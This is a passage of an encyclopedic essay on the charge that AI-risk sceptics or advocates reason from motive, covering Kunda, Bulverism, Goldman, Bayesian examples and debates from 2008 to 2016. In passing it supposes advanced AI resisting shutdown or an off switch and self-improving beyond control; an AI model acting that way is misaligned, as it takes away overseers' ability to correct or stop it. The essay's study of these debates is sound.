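# Attributing AI risk scepticism to motivated reasoning and career incentives

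## When a person's motives count as evidence

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Safety advocates argue that it could, and that work to prevent it should start now. Sceptics think the risk is negligible, too distant to work on, or badly argued for. In the 2010s most AI researchers did not share the advocates' fear. The two camps have argued about how AI systems work and how they might fail, but also about each other's motives. Some advocates have attributed the researchers' lack of concern to salaries, loyalty to the field or psychological denial, while some sceptics have attributed the warnings to religious feeling, fear, fundraising and self-regard.

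All of these are bias arguments, meaning arguments that a view deserves less weight because of what makes people hold it. Such an argument can be fair. If a doctor owns shares in a drug company, for example, that is relevant to judging the doctor's prescriptions. But a bias argument can also be an excuse for not listening. Much depends on distinguishing a conflict of interest from motivated reasoning. A conflict of interest is a stake in the answer, such as pay, funding or reputation, whether or not it affects the person's judgement. Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by what one would like to be true, usually without noticing. A payslip can be enough to document a conflict of interest, but showing that the stake distorted someone's judgement takes much more evidence.

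### Sinclair's line

A widely quoted argument about bias comes from the novelist Upton Sinclair, who ran for governor of California in 1934 as the Democratic nominee and lost. Sinclair recalled telling audiences, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." The line appears in *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked*, which he published within months of his defeat. Some Californian newspapers ran instalments before the book appeared, and Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* traces the line to an instalment in the Oakland Tribune of 11 December 1934. Gregory (1994), introducing a reprint, describes the book as a detailed account of the campaign and of his opponents' red-baiting.

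Others had made Sinclair's point before him. In 1893 the populist politician William Jennings Bryan wrote that it is useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on a financial interest, and that the only thing to do is outvote him. In a 1922 book by the English author C. E. M. Joad, a character called Mr Banks complains that no parson can admit an agnostic's arguments, since the parson's salary depends on not being refuted, and that doctors resist psychoanalysis and autosuggestion because the success of these treatments would make doctors unnecessary. Later writers sometimes credited Sinclair's sentence to the journalist H. L. Mencken. The economist Paul Krugman did so in 1995 but credited Sinclair in 2001. Quote Investigator found nothing to support the Mencken attribution.

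The salary argument, as people use it, is that somebody fails to understand something because their income depends on not understanding it. Nobody can fail to understand what isn't so, so anyone who uses the argument has already assumed that their own side is correct. This does little harm in front of a friendly crowd, but as a reply to someone who disagrees, it assumes the point at issue. Mr Banks's doctors, for example, may well have had the interest he ascribed to them, but autosuggestion still did not replace medicine.

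### How wanting something changes what people conclude

Sinclair did not explain how a salary affects a person's reasoning. Ziva Kunda, a psychologist at Princeton, proposed an explanation in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), after reviewing several decades of psychological experiments. Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it may be, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda argued that a directional goal steers the search through memory, so that people recall the facts and rules of inference that favour the conclusion they want. They use these to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if the case holds together, they accept the conclusion. They feel objective because they did go through reasons, but they don't realise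 that they would have recalled different ones with a different goal.

People also need a respectable case for what they believe, which limits the effect. In Kunda's words, they believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". In a 1989 experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, subjects read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and the progress of a serious disease. Subjects whose own habits made the result threatening listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They marked every part of the method down a little, but could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones.

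Kunda's earlier experiment, from 1987, matters more for the charges against AI researchers because it had a control group. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found an article about its dangers to women less convincing than women who consumed little. That result alone proves little, since the heavy consumers may already have thought caffeine was safe. Critics in the 1970s had raised this objection to the entire literature, arguing that people might draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions plausible, not because they want them to be true. So Kunda also gave the article to men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the claim. Heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ in how convincing they found it. Among the women, the gap appeared only when the article called the health risk serious.

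The critics' alternative explanation could also apply to an AI researcher who dismisses a warning. Someone who has spent twenty years building systems that fail in mundane ways has reason to expect more such failures, and may be wrong without engaging in motivated reasoning. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison group, like the men in Kunda's study, of people who know what the researcher knows but would lose nothing if the warning were true. Such people are hard to find in any specialised field, because most people who know the subject earn their living from it.

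Experts also engage in motivated reasoning. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, answering questions in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, points to studies in which expert scientists sometimes evaluated evidence in ways that favoured the results they hoped for. Kahan finds this humbling for everyone except readers whose own motivated reasoning lets them see the fault only in people who disagree with them.

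### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is wrong. Lewis named it after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary character in a 1941 essay that he expanded in 1944. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he didn't need to refute an opponent, and could simply assume the opponent was wrong and explain the mistake. But the father's theorem is true whatever his motive for asserting it.

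Lewis's other illustration shows why a claim should be checked before anyone looks for the motives behind it. Suppose someone does their accounts and concludes that they have a large balance at the bank. Studying their psychology can't establish whether this is wishful thinking; the only way to find out is to check the arithmetic. Their psychology becomes relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, when it may help to explain an error that has already been found.

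Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means inferring that a belief is true or false from facts about its origin. If an advocate dismisses a sceptic as a paid apologist, a listener can conclude that the advocate has not refuted the sceptic, but not that the sceptic is right. Lewis also saw that each side in a dispute can explain away the other's views by appealing to motives. Safety researchers themselves argued in 2019 over when anyone should make such appeals.

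### Say-so and reasons

Lewis chose examples in which listeners can check the claim by doing a sum. Most listeners can't check claims about AI risk, or about most other technical questions, for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the matter directly. It lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

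A person's interests count as evidence about how far to trust them because their word is worth something only if it has some connection with the truth. Goldman imagines a driver sitting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears someone nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he looks round and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A financial stake can also weaken the connection between what someone says and the truth. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored reports, but only 5 per cent of company-sponsored ones, reached unfavourable conclusions. He holds that a novice who has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of bias in the rival, and nothing else to go on is justified in trusting the rival more.

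Lewis and Goldman do not really conflict. Goldman's point is about testimony, where a person's say-so is taken as evidence, while Lewis's is about the reasons a person gives, which others can check without trusting the speaker. If the blindfolded man mentions a notice on the lamp post that bans lorries from the road, the driver can walk over and read it, so the blindfold does not matter. Similarly, a researcher paid by a technology company who asserts that there is nothing to worry about is giving testimony, and the salary affects how much weight that testimony deserves. If the researcher instead argues that a particular disaster scenario depends on a machine pursuing one fixed goal, and that systems trained in the current way do not behave like that, this is a technical objection, and others have to check it by looking at how the systems behave.

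In a real dispute, argument is harder to separate from testimony, because an expert's premises usually include results that the audience has to take on trust. Goldman notes that a novice can seldom check these results or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) gives a probabilistic account in which an argument's content and the reliability of its source interact to determine its strength. Kunda's mechanism adds the complication that a motivated arguer may offer reasons that are each true and leave out the ones that point the other way. Knowing the motive is then a good reason to look for what was left out, but the reasons given still need to be assessed.

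Skipping a critic's argument is a loss even for people who could not have followed it. Goldman suggests that if one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other never manages to, a novice has some indication of who knows more, even without being able to assess the rebuttals. That indication disappears when one side answers its critics by describing their motives. John Henry Newman complained in 1864 that an opponent had poisoned the wells, meaning that he had made readers suspicious in advance of anything Newman might say. The version of this that matters for AI is filtering, where people don't examine a criticism because they think its author's motives explain it.

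### What a bias does to the odds

How far should a motive lower the weight of testimony? Suppose the risk from AI is either small or large, and a listener initially thinks the two equally likely. Each unbiased expert is informed but fallible, and says "no serious risk" with probability 0.8 if the risk is small and 0.3 if it is large. The statement is therefore 2.67 times as likely if the risk is small (0.8 divided by 0.3). Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the starting odds by this likelihood ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 2.67 to 1, or a 73 per cent probability that the risk is small.

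Now suppose half of all experts would say "no serious risk" whatever the truth, and the listener cannot tell which half. The probability of hearing the denial is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the risk is small and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is large. The ratio falls to 1.38, and one denial moves the listener only to 58 per cent. If every expert would deny the risk regardless, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 50 per cent.

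| Share of experts who would deny the risk whatever the truth | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Belief that the risk is small, after one denial | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.67 | 73% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 1.79 | 64% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 58% | 3.5 |
| 75% | 1.15 | 54% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | no one warns |

The likelihood ratio of a denial falls towards 1 but never below it, so this kind of bias can make a denial uninformative but cannot turn it into evidence of danger. A listener who becomes more worried after hearing a well-paid researcher dismiss the risk has made an error, unless they have further information that biased experts deny the risk *more* readily when it is large, as a firm might if it knew of a defect and was hiding it. That is an accusation of concealment, and pointing to a salary does not establish it.

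The last column shows the effect of a warning from an expert in this group. Unbiased experts warn with probability 0.7 if the risk is large and 0.2 if it is small, a ratio of 3.5. With half the experts committed to denial, both probabilities halve, to 0.35 and 0.10, and the ratio is still 3.5. Warnings become rarer, but each still comes from someone responding to the evidence, and it raises the listener's probability that the risk is large from 50 to 78 per cent. This is the reasoning behind giving weight to a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker's own interests, such as a warning about one's own product. On these figures, it is exactly as strong evidence as an unbiased expert's warning. The harm has to be real, and a warning that also advertises how powerful the product is may partly serve the speaker's interests.

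The same calculation applies to advocates. Suppose that half of a group of experts would warn whatever the truth, because their income, standing or sense of purpose depends on it. The probability of a warning is then 0.85 if the risk is large and 0.6 if it is small. The ratio drops from 3.5 to 1.42, so a warning raises the listener's probability that the risk is large to 59 per cent, instead of the 78 per cent that an unbiased warning would produce. If a member of this group says the risk is small, that statement still favours a small risk by the full ratio of 2.67. If everyone in the group would warn regardless, a warning is not evidence for either a large risk or a small one.

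Sorting people into safety advocates and sceptics also creates a problem unrelated to their motives. People are classed by whether they warn of catastrophe or doubt it, so learning that a given advocate warns of it, or that a given sceptic doubts it, adds no information. The informative facts are how many people with relevant knowledge end up in each camp and how they got there.

If ten experts picked at random from the half-biased field all denied the risk, and each had judged independently, the ratios would multiply to about 26, enough to make the listener more than 96 per cent confident that the risk is small. Even a badly compromised field would then provide strong evidence. But experts read the same papers and listen to the same senior colleagues. Goldman shows that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as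 when the first is right. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. When a field or movement is nearly unanimous, its members' influence on one another can therefore matter as much as their salaries.

All these figures are illustrative, and dividing experts into the unbiased and the immovable is a simplification. Kunda's subjects slanted their judgements but still responded to evidence. An expert who does the same might deny the risk with probability 0.9 if it is small and 0.5 if it is large. The ratio is then 1.8, so the denial is still some evidence that the risk is small.

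The hard part of the calculation is estimating what share of experts are biased. Suppose biased experts always deny any serious risk, and a survey finds that 90 per cent of all experts deny it. A reader who is sure the risk is small expects 80 per cent of unbiased experts to deny it, so a biased share of 50 per cent is enough to explain the result. A reader who is sure the risk is large expects only 30 per cent of unbiased experts to deny it, and so concludes that 86 per cent of the field is biased. Both calculations are correct, but the second reader's low opinion of the experts follows from assuming a large risk, so it can't be used to defend that assumption. A useful estimate has to come from elsewhere, either from people with the same knowledge but different stakes, as in the caffeine experiment, or from what the same people say after their pay, job or audience has changed.

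## 2008–2013: why the AI field was thought to be unworried

In 2008 most of the people warning that AI might wipe out humanity worked outside the AI profession. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that received about $430,000 in gifts in 2009 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had a following on the community blog LessWrong. The warning centred on an "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes it as a process in which machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected such a machine to destroy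 humanity unless its designers had given it the right goals.

Few AI researchers engaged with this. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) thought the risks deserved serious discussion and regretted that "many laugh off such discussion", although it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. (Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a detailed critique of the institute in 2012.)

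### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the long-term future of their field. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel had 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent sceptics. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. The co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

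The panel's members saw value in more research on verifying how complex systems will behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was. But they also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The interim report contains little of that explanation, and a LessWrong reader who came across it complained of finding nothing from the panel that justified its position. Outsiders therefore had to rely mostly on the panel's word. Its members knew the field well, but they had discussed the question together, so their conclusion was weaker evidence than 25 independent opinions would have been.

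The report's closest thing to a reason is the pace of progress. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 because they could suddenly modify genes, whereas AI scientists, the co-chairs wrote, were openly somewhat disappointed with their field's progress. Bart Selman of Cornell, one of the co-chairs, later gave a similar account in *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and that the panel found them too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly, he thought, because machine perception had begun to work. This is one participant's recollection, but it counts against attributing the earlier calm to salaries, because some researchers began to worry once their systems worked, when they had at least as much to lose from a warning.

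The panel made a mild bias argument of its own to explain why other people were afraid. Horvitz and Selman mention popular novels and films about robots escaping control, and a tendency among futurists and the public to dwell on extreme outcomes.

### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who had given money to the institute but doubted some of its arguments, began emailing questions to AI researchers and others in 2011. He told them that he was not a journalist and wanted to publish their answers on a community blog. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, which carries his username, contains the final set of questions. Kruel asked when AI would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and whether it could then make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or a few years. He also asked how important it was to research the risks first, and how likely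 humanity was to go extinct because of a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees. Twenty gave full numerical answers about dates, and their median estimates gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2025, 50 per cent by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2070. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea "ludicrous", Brandon Rohrer said less than 1 per cent, and Peter Gacs said near 1 per cent. Michael Dyer, by contrast, thought it certain that humans would lose their dominance, and that we would survive only if our "robot masters" chose to keep some of us.

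These dates make it harder to argue that researchers were calm only because human-level AI seemed centuries away. Half of those who gave full forecasts thought it was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2035. But the sample was not typical, because AI Impacts classed ten of the 27 interviewees whose forecasts were detailed enough to use as researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. People trying to build AGI presumably tend to think it can be done soon. Larger surveys followed from 2016.

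Many interviewees gave reasons as well as numbers. William Uther said that most AI researchers were building tools without motives of their own, and that it isn't hard to include an off switch. Pei Wang argued that an adaptive system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so people can educate an AI to be friendly but can't prove in advance that it will be. He added that nobody had asked the Wright brothers to prove that aeroplanes were safe. David Plaisted had long been surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because he found the problems of AI so difficult. Dechter (2013), who had been toiling for months on an AI algorithm, was "not remotely worried" either in *Is AI scary?*. Most of these points are open to argument. For instance, a capable system might not let anyone use Uther's off switch.

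### What readers made of the answers

Kruel posted most of the interviews on LessWrong, where much of the argument in the comments was about substance. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave even odds that machines would do 80 per cent of human jobs by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance that they would then become superhuman within five years, yet he put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. One reader couldn't reconcile these numbers. Another replied that a machine built to fill orders for paperclips has no reason to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. Nilsson also thought that safety work should begin straight away on a small scale and grow as AGI came closer, so he is hard to class as either a sceptic or an advocate.

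Some readers suspected that the experts had never encountered the serious arguments, particularly Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect and improve themselves. Kruel had read the paper and found it unconvincing because he thought it assumed the kind of AI it was supposed to make predictions about. He doubted that it would change the experts' minds.

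Specialisation was another explanation. When Hayes answered "zero", one reader discounted his authority, arguing that narrow AI and general AI are different fields with misleadingly similar names. Another, Steve Rayhawk, suspected machine-learning researchers of "conceptual myopia": they might picture progress as better versions of their own systems, which were plainly too limited to redesign themselves. Either explanation would be Bulverism if it were offered instead of a reply to what the experts had said. Rayhawk suggested testing his by having Kruel ask respondents how much they knew about formal theories of optimal AI, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Kruel asked Uther, who knew all the theories on the list, and some approximations to AIXI quite well. He concluded from them that AI is hard. Knowing the theory had not alarmed him, though one interview is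 weak evidence.

Several readers blamed Kruel, saying that his questions were loaded, that phrases such as "provably friendly" would mean nothing to most researchers, and that a "wacky letter" might permanently put experts off the subject. Kruel replied that he had asked for feedback before writing to anyone, and that Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had listed the interviews among useful jobs for volunteers. He also reworded the questions. The complaint about wording has some force, since asking about AI that is "not provably non-dangerous" can lead an expert to argue about proof, as Wang did. Another reader objected that people were being uncharitable to the interviewees, who almost certainly knew more than their critics about the technical questions.

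Motives came up much less often. In a discussion of how to get candid answers, one reader imagined an AI expert telling a journalist that there's nothing to worry about, so look at this cute dancing robot and "give us more funding". The joke is about experts shaping what they say in public, which is different from motivated reasoning. In another thread, Kruel said that most researchers wanted tools to assist people and had little interest in autonomous AI. Someone replied that such work "can pay your bills today". Pay may well explain what researchers chose to build, but the reply doesn't show that it affected what they believed about the risk.

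### Yudkowsky's and Muehlhauser's explanations

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is the fullest attempt by an advocate to explain the field's indifference. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) begins by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He then describes cognitive biases that could produce this false confidence. One is anthropomorphism, the tendency to expect other minds to resemble human ones. He cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people who heard stories about a superintelligent computer that was everywhere at once still tended to imagine it much as they would a person. He also thinks the word "intelligence" makes people compare Einstein with an average person, when they should compare humans with mice, so they underestimate what a more intelligent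 machine could do.

People can make any of these errors without having a stake in the answer. The errors also aren't specific to AI researchers, so they can't explain why a researcher would be less worried than anyone else.

Yudkowsky attributed the field's apparent lack of worry to its history, though he said that he was speculating from personal discussions and had no privileged access to other people's psychology. AI researchers had repeatedly promised human-level machines and publicly failed to deliver them. He thought the field had responded by developing a taboo against talking about human-level AI, and a stronger one against claiming any ability not yet demonstrated in running code. Working on "Friendly AI", his term for AI designed to be safe and benevolent, sounded like a boast that your program was powerful enough to need it. Yudkowsky added that even mentioning human-level AI took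 some daring, and that people who had done so were tempted to congratulate themselves and go no further.

This account does involve a motive, since reputation is an interest, but it explains silence better than disbelief. A researcher who privately feared catastrophe might keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, but Kruel's interviewees were willing to discuss human-level AI and mostly still thought extinction unlikely, though they knew he intended to publish their names. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher looking back after ten years in the field also found the main reasons for the field's lack of concern "cultural and historical". In that researcher's account, disappointed hopes had by 2012 led most researchers to focus on specific tasks such as autonomous driving and to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed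 them as ignorant, often without knowing the arguments themselves.

Yudkowsky's plainest admission of motivated reasoning from these years is about his own, in a September 2008 post called *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He describes realising that he had carefully avoided updating his plans to build an AI for six years. He writes that "I'm not ready" is terribly difficult to say in AGI research, where both the public and one's colleagues want to see code.

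Muehlhauser does not seem to have written a comparable diagnosis. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that human-level AI might arrive this century and lead fairly quickly to an intelligence explosion. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker, apparently Muehlhauser, takes the field's indifference as given and says that MIRI needed to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

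### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Among the critics, Ben Goertzel was the most obvious target for the salary argument. He ran an AGI company, Novamente, and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He was also close to the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, had for a time given him the title of director of research, and still had him as an adviser. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) objected to the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race, though he accepted that AGI could do so.

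Goertzel said that he had never found a clear statement of the argument, so he assembled one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to undergo a "hard takeoff", improving itself so quickly that people can't stop it.
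4. A hard takeoff is very likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He also doubted that provable safety was feasible, and proposed building simple early AGIs, such as "artificial toddlers", and learning about their ethics by experiment.

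Goertzel wrote the post after readers influenced by the institute had swamped an earlier one about his own project. Some hoped that OpenCog would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody, and one compared going ahead without certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. These readers attacked what his work might do and did not address why he disagreed. The discussion on LessWrong was calmer. Several readers found his criticism reasonable. Others were puzzled that he had needed to reconstruct the argument, since his version matched what they had been reading for years, and one replied that if no single page refuted him, the institute should make writing one a priority. A reader who defended the scary idea argued that untested parts of ordinary software nearly always contain bugs, and that in a self-improving AI one of the untested parts would be whatever stops it from killing people. In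 January 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of points on which the two agreed. So although someone could have questioned Goertzel's motives, his criticism was still heard.

His post also suggests an explanation that doesn't require bias. Goertzel observed that anyone who fully accepted the scary idea should not work on practical AGI projects, and the institute's own researchers accordingly didn't. If people who find the danger convincing stay out of AGI or leave it, those who remain will be mostly sceptics, even if they all judged the evidence honestly. A poll of AGI builders would then understate how many informed people were worried. Similarly, an institute founded to prevent the catastrophe would attract mostly people who already found the danger convincing.

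### Who was supposed to be in it for the money

The salary argument is rare in these texts. Yudkowsky attributed researchers' neglect of safety to bias, embarrassment and lack of preparation, and the readers who discounted Kruel's experts mostly thought them uninformed or too specialised. The only salaries LessWrong readers examined in detail were the institute's. Kruel thought the arguments justified such an organisation but saw no sign that it needed more donations, and a reader responded by posting figures from its 2009 accounts, including salaries.

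Yudkowsky did make one prediction about money and the motives of future safety researchers. In the 2008 chapter, he wrote that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for work on Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would at once rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant, without being "genuinely interested in the problem". He thought that while the subject remained unfashionable, one could at least assume that anyone who spoke about it was sincere.

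## 2014–2019: denial and tribalism as explanations of researchers' scepticism

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the case for worrying about AI to a much larger audience. BioEdge reported that it became a New York Times bestseller and was endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Stephen Hawking also warned about AI. In January 2015 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, drafted an open letter calling for research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". According to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Researchers who thought the risk of catastrophe was negligible could sign it too, since they also wanted AI to work properly.

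Some journalists responded by contrasting the celebrities' views with those of experts. The blogger Scott Alexander collected examples in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). A writer for Popular Science reported that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. Another, at Fusion, described how Andrew Ng of the search company Baidu reacted to hearing Musk or Hawking on the subject: "you can practically hear him facepalming". On the blog Marginal Revolution, Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and asked what actual researchers thought.

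At least one LessWrong reader had already explained researchers' scepticism as motivated reasoning. In December 2014 Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the 2009 Asilomar panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. In the thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (2014), someone summarised his case as "AGI won't happen, at least not any time soon" and asked whether there was reason to think he was wrong. A reply began "It must be motivated cognition", on the grounds that no smart person could reach this conclusion without an enormous blind spot. The reply may have been a joke. Taken literally, it is Bulverism, because its only evidence of Etzioni's bias is that he disagreed. The thread also mentioned that he had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, which is a reason to doubt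 that he had avoided the subject.

### Was there a consensus to explain?

Alexander thought the journalists had cherry-picked the same few sceptics, mainly Ng and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook. He answered with a list of ten other prominent researchers, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), said that future AIs "will not be under our control". David McAllester, who had chaired the 2009 panel's discussion of long-term control, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves one day and called this "incredibly dangerous". The "overall skepticism" that the panel's chairs reported was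 not unanimous.

To be on Alexander's list, a researcher had to have made several strong statements about either extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines overtake people. The list therefore included some who expected a singularity without fearing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, predicted that machines would surpass humans by 2050 and looked forward to it. The list is good evidence against the claim that no real expert shares the fear, but a dozen names can't show how much of the field was worried, and most researchers may not have been.

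Alexander's more surprising claim was that the two camps hardly disagreed. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for some thought and precautions. Eric Horvitz, another supposed sceptic, thought the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander thought both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on research. He accepted that they differed on whether AI might improve too fast for people to react once the danger was visible, but he saw little sign that most researchers with opinions understood the fast scenario. This charge of unfamiliarity is easier to test than a charge of bias, because one can ask people what they have read.

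In the comments, a reader remarked that people who are optimistic about superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that he could accept someone distrusting AI researchers' warnings as biased, as long as that person didn't also distrust outsiders' warnings as ignorant, because the two objections together rule out trusting anyone. Another reader answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That position is logically sound, but someone who takes it can't rely on anyone's testimony about AI risk and has to assess the arguments directly.

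### Etzioni's poll

To try to settle what experts thought, Etzioni had AAAI send an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, a title for people who have contributed to the field, usually for ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) and then read, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

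| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered 92.5 per cent of the replies. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

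The magazine then ran a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had asked about this in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly on balance or catastrophically. Bostrom's argument also did not depend on superintelligence being close. He had written that this was "no part of the argument", and he thought the dates in his own survey were too early.

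Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted the answer of one of the best-known advocates in the field as evidence that experts weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell compared this interpretation with ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also rejected Etzioni's complaint that people who warn of doom forget AI's benefits, saying that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity.

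These criticisms of the poll are correct, and they are enough to discredit the headline. Dafoe and Russell were less careful when they suggested that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The fellows had no way to express a probability, so someone who thought superintelligence would probably come in a century or two would have ticked the same box as someone who was certain of it. Dafoe and Russell also passed over the real scepticism of the quarter of respondents who said that superintelligence would never arrive.

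Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of an *ad hominem* attack on Bostrom. They also wrote that, having designed a survey likely to produce the answer "more than 25 years", he "springs his trap". The phrase implies that he meant to mislead, but they gave no evidence of this. They did not speculate about why he was a sceptic, and they didn't need to, because they were criticising the survey question and the conclusion he drew from it.

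Dafoe had a stake of his own as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, although the author note under the article mentions only Yale. That would matter if he had asked readers to take his word that Bostrom's book was sound. It doesn't affect the objection that the survey didn't ask about danger, because any reader could check that.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He said they all agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He called his data unique but did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years", and he said of the remaining differences that "time will tell". In an interview with Inverse he said that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over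 50 or 100 years or more. He was sceptical in that he thought the problem was too distant to be urgent, but it is hard to describe this as a refusal to consider the danger.

### Russell's "forms of denial"

Russell kept collecting objections and answered them in a 2017 paper, then at greater length in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He divides technical audiences' reactions into three kinds, in a passage that *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes at length. Some people deny that there is a real problem. Others deflect: they accept the problem but argue against working on it, on the grounds that it is unsolvable, that other things matter more, or that it is better not to mention it. A third group proposes an instant solution that begins "can't we just".

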